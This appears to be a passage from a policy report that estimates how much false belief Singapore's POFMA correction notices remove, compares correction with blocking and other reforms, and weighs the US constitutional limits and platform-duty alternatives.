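| Notice on the post only, with one falsehood in ten corrected | 0.1 × [0 + 0.2 × 0.9] × 0.5 × 0.6 | 0.5% |

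### Where the inputs come from

| Input | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage (c) | 1 for a corrected claim, 0.1 for all falsehoods | Assumed; similar rates measured on X |
| Views before the correction (s) | 0.8 | Assumed; about 0.6 measured on X |
| Earlier viewers notified (r) | 0 or 0.5 | Assumed; never measured |
| Later viewers who notice (w) | 0.9 | Assumed |
| Belief effect (e) | 0.5 | Measured, roughly, in experiments |
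| Durability (d) | 0.6 | Measured, roughly, in experiments |

Nobody knows c for Singapore, because nobody has counted the falsehoods there. On X, Community Notes appeared on 10% of the popular hurricane falsehoods that de la Fuente and colleagues sampled. Indicator's *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* looked at posts that the American bureau of AFP, a news agency, had fact-checked since April 2025. Notes appeared on 20.5% of those posts on X and 3.0% on Instagram. Coverage of all falsehoods is probably lower, because professionals had already debunked the claims in this sample.

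The value of s depends on the kind of falsehood. In 2023 about three-fifths of the views on a widely seen X post came before its Community Note was shown. Ministers' orders take longer, a median of six days in the eleven dated cases, so s should be higher for an ordinary post. It could be lower for an article or a YouTube video that people keep finding through search.

The value of w, the share of later viewers who notice the correction, is generous. In the experiment with the EU's AI label, 97.8% of participants remembered seeing it, but they were paid to take part. Only about a third of American adults recalled seeing the court-ordered tobacco signs in shops. If only 45% of later viewers noticed the POFMA notice on a post, it would remove 2.7% of the false belief instead of 5.4%.

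The weakest input is r. *Prosocial Design in Trust and Safety* (2025) found no tests on real platforms of corrections sent to people who had already seen a falsehood. Singapore's orders to notify earlier viewers are the obvious place to measure this, but neither the ministries nor the platforms appear to have published how many people opened the notices.

There is better evidence that a late correction works on people who read it. In *Timing matters when correcting fake news*, corrections shown after a headline lowered belief in it a week later about as much as corrections shown alongside it, while those shown beforehand had no detectable effect. The later corrections came immediately after the headlines, so this doesn't prove that a notice would work days later. But Coppock and colleagues' fact-checks still worked when tested an average of thirteen days after the falsehoods first appeared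 online.

The value of e is roughly the share of a falsehood's effect that corrections remove in experiments. A durability (d) of 0.6 lies between the shares that Coppock and colleagues measured after one week and after two, so it describes a reader about ten days after the correction. For the low case, Carey, Guess and colleagues found no lasting benefit in *The ephemeral effects of fact-checks on COVID-19 misperceptions*, and if d is zero, the whole product is zero.

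### Which quantity matters most

Since the formula multiplies c, e and d, a 10% improvement in any one of them has the same effect. But coverage can rise tenfold from 0.1, while e can at most double.

The table below starts from a case in which one falsehood in ten is corrected, and only by a notice on the post. This removes 0.54% of false belief. Each row changes one input and keeps the others the same. The improved values are assumptions about what a determined government might achieve.

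| Input changed | Start | Better value | Share removed | Perfect value | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage (c) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.1% | 1 | 5.4% |
| Earlier viewers notified (r) | 0 | 0.5 | 1.7% | 1 | 2.9% |
| Views before the correction (s) | 0.8 | 0.73 | 0.7% | 0 | 2.7% |
| Belief effect (e) | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.8% | 1 | 1.1% |
| Durability (d) | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7% | 1 | 0.9% |
| Later viewers who notice (w) | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.6% | 1 | 0.6% |

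Coverage matters most in principle, but no system comes close to correcting everything. Of the six better values, notifying earlier viewers gives the largest gain. Improving the notice itself helps less, although it is probably the cheapest change. In the experiments in *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time*, corrections that labelled both the false and the true detail kept belief lower than those that labelled only one. All six better values together would remove about 7.5% of false belief, far more than 0.5% but still less than a tenth.

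The formula also gives a rough estimate of how much notification would offset extra volume. If AI doubled the number of falsehoods that people see and ministers corrected no more than before, c would halve, and so would the share removed. Notifying about 23% of earlier viewers would offset that. Notifying half of them would offset slightly more than a threefold increase in falsehoods.

### Halving the delay or notifying past viewers

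Comparing these two options requires knowing how quickly a falsehood reaches the people who will believe it. Tokita, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring receptivity to misinformation at scale on a social media platform*, estimated this for 139 popular American news articles, 37 of them false or misleading. They used Twitter data to work out who could have seen each article, and surveys to estimate how likely people of each political leaning were to believe it. An article's receptive audience was the users likely to believe it among those it reached in two weeks. The average false article reached half of that audience within three hours and 60.8% within six.

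Halving a six-hour delay would therefore lower s from 0.61 to about 0.50. The curve flattens after six hours. The remaining 39% of the audience arrives over nearly six doublings of the time, or about seven percentage points per doubling. Halving a six-day delay would then lower s from 0.8 to about 0.73 at best.

| Delay | Notice on the post only | Delay halved | Half of earlier viewers notified |
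|---|---|---|---|
| Six hours | 10.6% | 13.5% | 19.7% |
| Six days | 5.4% | 7.3% | 17.4% |

In both rows, notifying past viewers removes much more false belief than halving the delay, and the difference is larger when the correction is late. After six days, a platform would need to notify only about 8% of earlier viewers to match the gain from halving the delay, so notification could still do better even if many people ignored the notices.

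Halving the delay is also hard. For about 30,000 health-related notes on X, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found a median of 10.4 hours before anyone wrote a first note, and another 7.2 hours of voting before a verdict. Eliminating the vote would still have left more than half of the total delay.

The comparison measures only belief, though, so the formula greatly understates the value of speed for a rumour that people act on within hours, such as one about a station closure.

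### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes each viewer sees the claim once. People who later see reworded versions without a notice will probably believe the claim more than the formula predicts, so it overestimates how much false belief a correction removes when a campaign repeats a claim in many wordings, which AI makes cheap to do.

*Deterrence.* A correction might make its target more careful, which would prevent some false posts. The evidence from X is discouraging. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (Chuai, Renault and colleagues, 2026) followed 19,854 accounts for four weeks before and after, comparing those that got a visible note with those whose proposed notes never appeared. The first note changed the number of original posts by −0.1% (plausible range −2.7% to +2.6%) and did not detectably reduce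 the number of misleading ones.

The quarter of accounts that had posted the most misleading material beforehand, as judged by a GPT model, went on to post 10.2% more than the comparison accounts. There was weaker evidence that their misleading posts also rose, by 8.3%. A note on X carries no legal penalty, so POFMA could deter people more, though it doesn't seem to have deterred The Online Citizen. Zero deterrence seems a fair starting assumption.

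The formula treats its inputs as independent, but early viewers of a false article are more likely to believe it. Tokita and colleagues estimated that 42.8% of the people who saw a false article in its first hour were receptive to it, compared with 37.7% of those who first saw it around the 24th hour. Weighting viewers accordingly would make only a small difference, raising s from 0.80 to about 0.82.

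The implied truth effect could matter much more, because it would make the uncorrected falsehoods more believable. If one falsehood in ten is corrected, the notices remove 0.54% of all false belief, and a 0.6% increase in belief in the other nine would cancel that. Singaporeans may well infer nothing from the absence of a rarely used government notice, but nobody has checked, and a 0.6% increase would be very hard to detect.

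### What spread adds

The formula also leaves out sharing. A notice that discourages people from reposting a claim keeps others from seeing it, which is better than correcting them later. On X, notes cut later views by 13.5%. If the same cut applied to the 20% of views that come after the correction, a notice on the post would remove about 7.4% of the false belief instead of 5.4%. This is optimistic for most POFMA orders, because notes that took more than 47 hours to appear had almost no effect on total reposts.

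Simulations suggest that reduced sharing can achieve much more when it starts early and applies widely. Bak-Coleman, Kennedy and colleagues (2022), in *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation*, built a model from 10.5 million tweets about false or misleading stories in the 2020 American election. They borrowed the idea from models of diseases that spread mainly through a few highly infectious people. Time runs in five-minute steps:

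expected posts = exp(α + β × virality)

new virality = old virality × decay + log(total followers of the accounts that just posted)

Here α is the baseline level of discussion, and β is how strongly virality produces new posts. Virality is how visible the story is across the platform. It rises when accounts with many followers post and decays as people lose interest. Bak-Coleman and colleagues fitted the model separately to 454 bursts of activity, then reran each one with different interventions.

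Small reductions in sharing compounded as posts spread through the network. A nudge that made everyone 10% less likely to share misinformation cut the total number of posts by 26.4%, and a 20% nudge cut it by 40.3%. Reducing every story's virality by 10%, starting four hours after the story began, cut posts by 45.3%. The benefit was much smaller when the platform did this for only a fifth of stories, so coverage limits these measures too.

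The main result is for a modest combination of measures. After two hours, the platform reduces the virality of 5% of the content by 10%, and after four hours it removes a fifth of that content. A nudge cuts individual sharing by 10%. Accounts that Twitter had already banned stay banned, and verified or very large accounts are banned after three separate false stories. Together these measures cut misinformation posts by 53.3%, with a plausible range from 48.2% to 58.2%. A tougher version cut them by 63.0%.

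These results come from simulations of assumed interventions, though the model reproduces the observed number of posts well. It covers one platform, and the researchers excluded stories that it fitted poorly, including the heavily reported claims about Dominion voting machines. Nobody has tested the combination on a real network.

The model also counts posts, but belief depends on who sees them. In simulations by Tokita and colleagues, making people 75% less likely to retweet a false article reduced its receptive audience by at most 16.5%, because accounts with many followers had often shared it early. They also simulated fact-check labels, assuming from earlier experiments that a label makes people 25% less likely to retweet an article and 17% less likely to believe it. Labels applied instantly to every false article cut the receptive audience by up to 22.4%. Since the belief effect alone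 would give 17%, reduced sharing added only about five points.

Even if false belief fell in proportion to the number of posts, corrections would add little to the modest combination, which would remove 53.3% of the false belief by itself. Adding correction notices to one in ten of the remaining falsehoods would raise that to about 53.6%.

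## What could lawmakers change, and what would it cost?

Lawmakers could require platforms to notify people who have already seen a falsehood, which would make each mandated correction remove about three times as much false belief. They could also extend each order to every version of a claim. Both changes would spread a mistaken ruling further, and neither would stop ministers from ruling on claims about themselves, which is the main complaint about Singapore's law. Governments are turning to blocking, which prevents more false belief than a notice but leaves readers unable to judge the claim.

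### Orders against a claim

An order to a platform covers one post and its identical copies, so a producer can escape it by rewording the script. Lawmakers could extend it to any post that makes substantially the same claim. This would raise coverage and almost eliminate delay for later versions, which would carry the notice from the first view. Under the assumptions behind the earlier estimates, a notice added after 80% of the views removes 5.4% of the false belief a post causes, while one present from the start removes 27%.

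Singapore has already given one body a power this broad. The Online Safety Commission, which opened on 29 June 2026 to help victims of online abuse, can order six large platforms to block a whole "class" of material, including posts not yet published, according to the Ministry of Law's *Online Safety Commission Launch Annex*. The ministry's example is all material with particular hashtags or slurs aimed at a victim. A text search can find a slur, but software would have to judge meaning to recognise that two differently worded videos both claim Singapore's port is finished.

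Such software will make mistakes. Suppose people in Singapore watch 100,000 new videos a day, 60 of which repeat the port claim. Software that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the rest would flag 54 videos correctly and about 10 wrongly. The wrong ones would probably include news reports and fact-checks about the claim, because these most resemble the videos that repeat it. An official could check all 64 videos each day before any notice went up. But if ministers issued 14 such orders in a year and none expired, officials would have about 900 videos to check every day by the end of the year.

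A mistaken ruling would do more damage than a mistaken match. Today, a mistaken ruling puts a wrong notice on one post and its copies, but if the order covered the claim itself, the notice would go on every accurate post that makes the claim.

Lawmakers could also specify whether correction orders cover chatbots' answers. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (Abbas, Chesterman and Putra, 2026), a survey of 409 laws and policies on false and harmful information, describes a May 2026 ruling by a Munich court. The court held that Google could be directly liable for false statements in AI Overviews, its AI-written search summaries, because they were Google's own content. The ruling is a preliminary injunction, and Google has appealed. If Singapore's courts reasoned the same way, a minister could treat an AI company as the speaker and order it to correct an answer.

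### A duty to notify earlier viewers

Ministers can already order listed platforms to notify people who saw a falsehood before it was corrected, but they choose when to do so. Lawmakers could make notification the default. Of all the options, this one improves corrections' reach most, with a threefold gain if half of the earlier viewers read the notice.

Singapore's parliament has written a version of this for private victims. *Section 35 — Right‑of‑reply (online service) direction*, reproduced on LawPlayer, allows the Commission to make a platform show a reply to everyone who opens a false post. A large platform may also have to show the reply on identical copies and send it to everyone it knows to have seen the post or a copy. The Commission couldn't use this power when it opened, because the provisions on the three harms the power covers, including the publication of false material, were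 not yet in force.

X already voluntarily notifies people who liked, reposted or replied to a post that later gets a Community Note. A legal duty would also have to cover people who only viewed the post, who are usually the large majority.

Fatigue from correction notices would be slight at the present rate. Ministers have dealt with 92 cases in 81 months, so even someone who saw every corrected falsehood would have received about one notice a month. Fatigue would grow quickly if orders covered whole claims. People would also lose some privacy, because platforms would have to keep records of who watched what, though they could delete them fairly soon. The slowest of the eleven dated corrections came 26 days after the falsehood, so keeping records for 30 days would have been enough for all eleven.

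Lawmakers should also require platforms to publish how many people received and opened each notice. This would cost little and would provide the most important data missing from estimates of a notice's effect.

### Fixed deadlines

A deadline for platforms would shorten only the delay after a direction is issued, which was two of the seven days in the States Times Review case. Each direction already sets a time limit for the recipient, so a fixed limit in the Act would change little.

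A deadline for ministers would have a larger effect, though perhaps a harmful one. If they had to act within 48 hours or not at all, eight of the eleven dated corrections would not have been issued. Lawmakers could instead let ministers issue a provisional notice within hours, saying that officials are checking the claim. The notice would lapse after two days unless the minister published the facts. That would suit the Woodlands rumour, but it would also let a minister cast doubt on an embarrassing news story for two days without consequence.

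Short deadlines carry a different risk when the order is to remove content. India's three-hour limit on certain lawful orders leaves little time for legal review, so a company's safest course is to obey. A platform can take down a mistaken correction notice the next day with little harm done, but restoring a post about a protest after the protest is over doesn't help much.

Singapore's rules for victims' complaints are more careful. The Ministry of Law gives 12 services, including WhatsApp and Telegram, six hours to respond to the most explicit intimate images, 24 hours for other image-based abuse and 48 hours for other harms. A platform that misses its deadline can still show a court that meeting it wasn't reasonable (Ministry of Law, *The Online Safety Commission Begins Operations on 29 June 2026*, 2026). A correction law could copy both the varied deadlines and this defence, with the shortest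 deadlines for rumours that people act on at once.

### The right language and platform

Requiring a correction in the same language and format as the falsehood should increase the share of viewers who notice it, and probably its effect on their beliefs. Parliament could add this requirement to the rule that a platform's notice must be "easily perceived". The government could also add YouTube and WeChat to the list of platforms for general corrections, so that one spoken Mandarin notice could correct a claim across many channels.

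These are the cheapest changes available. They would need translators who can tell when slang or a cultural reference carries the false claim. They would also interfere more with the speaker, since a spoken notice at the start of a video delays its message, unlike a line of text underneath. General notices would make sense only for falsehoods that have already spread widely.

### Action against accounts and networks

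Closing a network of fake accounts removes all its claims at once, including those no official has checked. This raises coverage more cheaply than any correction, but it does nothing for people who have already seen the claims. POFMA's power to do this applies only to fake or automated accounts, and ministers have never used it.

The Commission's powers are broader. It can have large platforms restrict any new accounts that an abuser opens, which matters because new channels quickly replaced the ones YouTube closed over the videos about Lawrence Wong. It can also order a platform to reduce engagement with a class of material, similar to the cuts in visibility that worked well in simulations by Bak-Coleman and colleagues. But the Commission acts on reports from victims of particular harms, so an invented story about the port wouldn't qualify. To use these powers against such stories, Parliament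 would have to add them to POFMA.

Officials with the power to close networks could mistake people who agree with each other for a network. When Singapore's government blocked 14 posts about the country's Indian community in June 2026, the Ministry of Home Affairs said it had seen "deliberate efforts" to spread more such content. A month later, the ministry's *Investigation findings on social media posts targeting Singapore’s Indian community* (2026) reported no evidence of a coordinated campaign by any government or organisation. Both statements can be true, because individuals can spread something deliberately without an organisation behind them. Proof of coordination can also be missing a month into an investigation, as it was here, but a power to close networks is most useful in the first few days.

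Neo Kok Beng, a nominated MP, asked in parliament whether Singapore's laws were too reactive. Goh Pei Ming replied that the government's options included "going upstream", Hamzah reported. The government would have less evidence if it acted earlier, so a stronger power should at least expire quickly unless the government publishes its reasons.

### From correction to blocking

Singapore has blocked several sets of posts this year under laws other than POFMA. In March 2026 the police gave Meta five orders over a video of a man stepping on a Quran. The original was already gone, but MHA said people had reposted it elsewhere. Singapore blocked the 14 posts about the Indian community in June. The Online Safety Commission, whose main tools are removal and restriction, opened three weeks later.

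Singapore's ministers have kept using correction directions, and the police blocked the posts in these cases as likely offences against racial or religious harmony, not as falsehoods. But the cases fit a wider pattern. Abbas and colleagues found that more of the instruments in their survey provide for prison (59%) or allow authorities to require removal (41%) than allow them to require correction (26%).

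Blocking is tempting partly because it reduces false belief more than a notice does. The table compares the two for one falsehood, again assuming that 80% of the views come before the government acts. A correction removes half of a reader's false belief and 60% of that effect lasts, so each reader it reaches counts as 0.3 of a false belief removed.

| Action | Calculation | False belief removed or prevented |
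|---|---|---|
| Notice on the post | 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.3 | 5.4% |
| Notice, and half of earlier viewers notified | (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5) × 0.3 | 17.4% |
| Blocking | 0.2 × 1 | 20% |
| Blocking, and half of earlier viewers notified | 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3 | 32% |

The 20% figure assumes that nobody finds the claim elsewhere. Blocking would still do as well as a notice unless about 73% of the people it kept from seeing the post saw another version, which could easily happen if AI has reworded the claim hundreds of times. A notice with notification does nearly as well as blocking alone and leaves the post up.

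Some material is also hard to correct because it contains few checkable claims. According to MHA, one theme of the June posts was that Singapore owes its stability to its Chinese majority rather than its multiracial policy, and another was that Indian politicians would favour Indian immigrants. The first is an interpretation of history and the second is a prediction, so a notice giving the census figures would refute neither.

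Blocking posts doesn't address concerns about immigration either. The Online Citizen's *Public response to MHA's OCHA action on anti-Indian content centres on immigration* (2026) reported that thousands of commenters responded to the June orders mainly by raising immigration and jobs. Comment sections are a poor sample of public opinion, and the outlet is critical of the government. Still, removing a post won't make people resent immigration any less, and the ministry's statement summarised the posts for people who had never seen them.

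### When ministers judge claims about themselves

The most serious objection to strengthening POFMA is that ministers use it to defend themselves. The Online Citizen argues that most cases have targeted politicians, independent media and activists, while the AI-made videos about Wong led to no directions.

Heavy use against a few critics could mean that ministers single them out, or that the critics publish more falsehoods. Abbas and colleagues conclude that the evidence isn't enough to distinguish selective enforcement from repeated non-compliance, and that both may be true. Telling them apart would require a list of the false claims that ministers saw and chose not to correct, which the government doesn't publish.

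Ministers have to choose which false statements to correct. Sim Ann, a senior minister of state, said in June that regulating everything online is unfeasible and that the government concentrates on matters of national and public interest (Tan, 2026, *S'pore takes targeted approach to online regulation*). That is sensible, but a biased minister could correct only his opponents, even if every correction were accurate. On appeal, a court can decide whether a statement was false, but not whether the minister should have left it alone.

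The government usually replies that the original post stays visible and that courts can review an order. The visibility of the post is a good defence of correction, because a reader who distrusts the minister can read it and decide. That defence doesn't apply to blocking, so each step from correction towards blocking weakens the government's case. Court review is a weaker defence than it sounds, because the speaker has to prove the statement true and must display the notice while trying to do so.

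Lawmakers could have someone other than the minister make the first decision when a claim concerns the minister's own ministry. Singapore already transfers these decisions from ministers to senior civil servants during election campaigns. The Online Safety Commission offers another model. People can ask it to reconsider an order within 14 days for free, then appeal for S$200 to a six-member panel that includes lawyers, a psychologist and a psychiatrist. The person who posted the material can apply even if the order went to a platform. The panel isn't fully independent of the government, though, since a minister appoints its members for three-year terms.

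An independent check before each correction would make corrections only slightly less effective. Suppose the check took two days, so that a typical correction came after eight days instead of six. By the earlier estimate of how views build up, the share of views before the correction would rise from 80% to about 83%. A notice on the post would then remove 4.6% of the false belief instead of 5.4%. If the platform also notified half of the earlier viewers, the share removed would fall from 17.4% to 17.0%. Emergencies, such as a false report that a station has closed, would need an exception that lets the check follow the correction.

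Independent judges would still make mistakes, especially over humour. In 2019, Singapore's Media Literacy Council listed satire as a kind of fake news in a public education campaign, then had to correct itself (Chesterman 2025, *Lawful but Awful*). Software can also misread humour. Purnell describes an AI-written Community Note that correctly identified where a meme character came from but missed that the post was a joke. On X, volunteers can reject such a note before it appears. A law that turned software's drafts into correction orders within hours would remove that protection.

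Other governments may copy Singapore's law without having its courts or civil service. Chesterman found that laws against online falsehoods appeared first in poorer and less free countries, though their number is now growing fastest in the West. Countries whose laws include correction powers have a weaker rule of law, with a median score of −0.38 against 0.05 for the others on a World Bank index that runs from about −2.5 to 2.5. Abbas and colleagues found almost no such gap for removal powers. These are only correlations, but they suggest that correction isn't automatically the liberal option. A government that controls the courts can use compulsory corrections to put its own account beside every critical report.

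### What American courts allow

Lawmakers in the United States have far fewer of these options. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as to silence them, and it protects many false statements. Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to laws that single out speech by its content, so the government must prove a compelling interest and use the least restrictive way of serving it. Rules against misinformation rarely meet that standard, according to *The Illusory Normativity of Rights-Based AI Regulation* (2025).

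The main exception covers advertising. The government may require businesses to disclose plain, uncontroversial facts so that customers aren't deceived, such as meat's country of origin. This is roughly why a court could make Listerine's owner admit that the mouthwash doesn't prevent colds. The exception doesn't help much with a post about a minister, where the facts are usually in dispute.

*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) shows how strictly courts apply the First Amendment online. The case concerned a California law that made social media companies publish and report information about how they moderate content. A federal appeals court held that the law was probably unconstitutional, even though transparency was a legitimate aim. FIRE, a free-speech group that had filed a brief against the law, recounts the ruling in *Wave of state-level AI bills raise First Amendment problems*.

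The other case, *Kohls v. Bonta*, concerned election deepfakes. Christopher Kohls, who uses AI to make parodies of politicians, challenged a state law against "materially deceptive" election content. The law allowed parody only with a label at least as large as any other text on the screen, and the label would have filled the whole picture on Kohls's video. A federal judge applied strict scrutiny and blocked most of the law in October 2024, then struck it down in August 2025. He also found that Section 230 overrode a companion law requiring large platforms to remove or label such material.

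An American version of POFMA would have nearly every feature that these courts objected to. It would compel speech, often about politics, because an official had judged a particular statement false. Narrower rules are more likely to survive in court. The Supreme Court upheld disclaimer requirements for election advertising in *Citizens United* (2010). That ruling should help states that require political committees to label AI-made adverts, but not states that want labels on everything made with AI.

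FIRE also argues that compulsory labels would make unlabelled fakes look more trustworthy, and the image experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues partly supports this. FIRE's claim that AI hasn't materially affected any American election is less secure, because one close election could disprove it. Proof of harm would help a state show a compelling interest, but the state would still have to show that no less restrictive measure would work.

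American officials can still publish their own corrections, buy advertisements and pay for lessons in spotting falsehoods. But they can't threaten companies into suppressing speech, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). A private request to a platform is therefore legally risky if it comes from an official who regulates the company.

### Leave it to users, or put duties on platforms?

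Purnell argues that the American restrictions are an advantage. He thinks Community Notes works because nobody needs permission to write a note, and notes appear only when political opponents agree on them. He wants Congress to avoid anything like the EU's Digital Services Act, keep Section 230 and override state AI rules that would burden the individuals behind many of the best AI note writers. But he wants the government to keep funding its statistical agencies. Notes disputing factual claims cited those agencies more than 3,500 times in seven months.

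The strongest argument in this case is that mistaken notes on X do little harm, because raters usually keep unnecessary ones hidden. Its main weakness is that nobody has to provide the service. Most falsehoods on X get no note, notes often appear after most of the views, and the company can change the system whenever it likes. Meta showed how quickly a company can withdraw such a service when it ended its American fact-checking programme in 2025.

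The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to assess risks, undergo audits and give researchers access to data, so Purnell's description of it as a system of official arbiters of truth is not quite right. The Commission's first fine under the law, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for misleading verification badges and poor access to advertising records and data, not for hosting particular claims. But officials who can fine a company may influence what it removes without ordering a removal.

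Duties like these have done better in court than official rulings on truth. Legal challenges defeated both India's fact-check unit and Mongolia's criminal law on false information. Abbas and colleagues found no platform-duty law that a court had struck down by the end of 2025, but their survey leaves out state laws, so it doesn't count California's defeats. X is also contesting its European fine. Politics can be as much of an obstacle as the courts. Australia dropped a misinformation bill in 2024 after objections about free speech. The Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), published in draft in September 2026, takes a broader approach.

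Lawmakers could combine the two approaches by requiring large platforms to notify earlier viewers whenever a correction from users, fact-checkers or a court appears on a post. Ministers would not choose which claims to correct or write the notices. Corrections would reach more people, but the requirement would not help with posts that nobody had corrected. In the United States, it would probably face a compelled-speech challenge of its own.

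A duty of this kind would also be slow to enforce. The European Commission took almost two years to go from opening its case against X to its first decision, so the duty can change how a platform treats corrections in general but can't make the platform act on a particular rumour the morning it appears.
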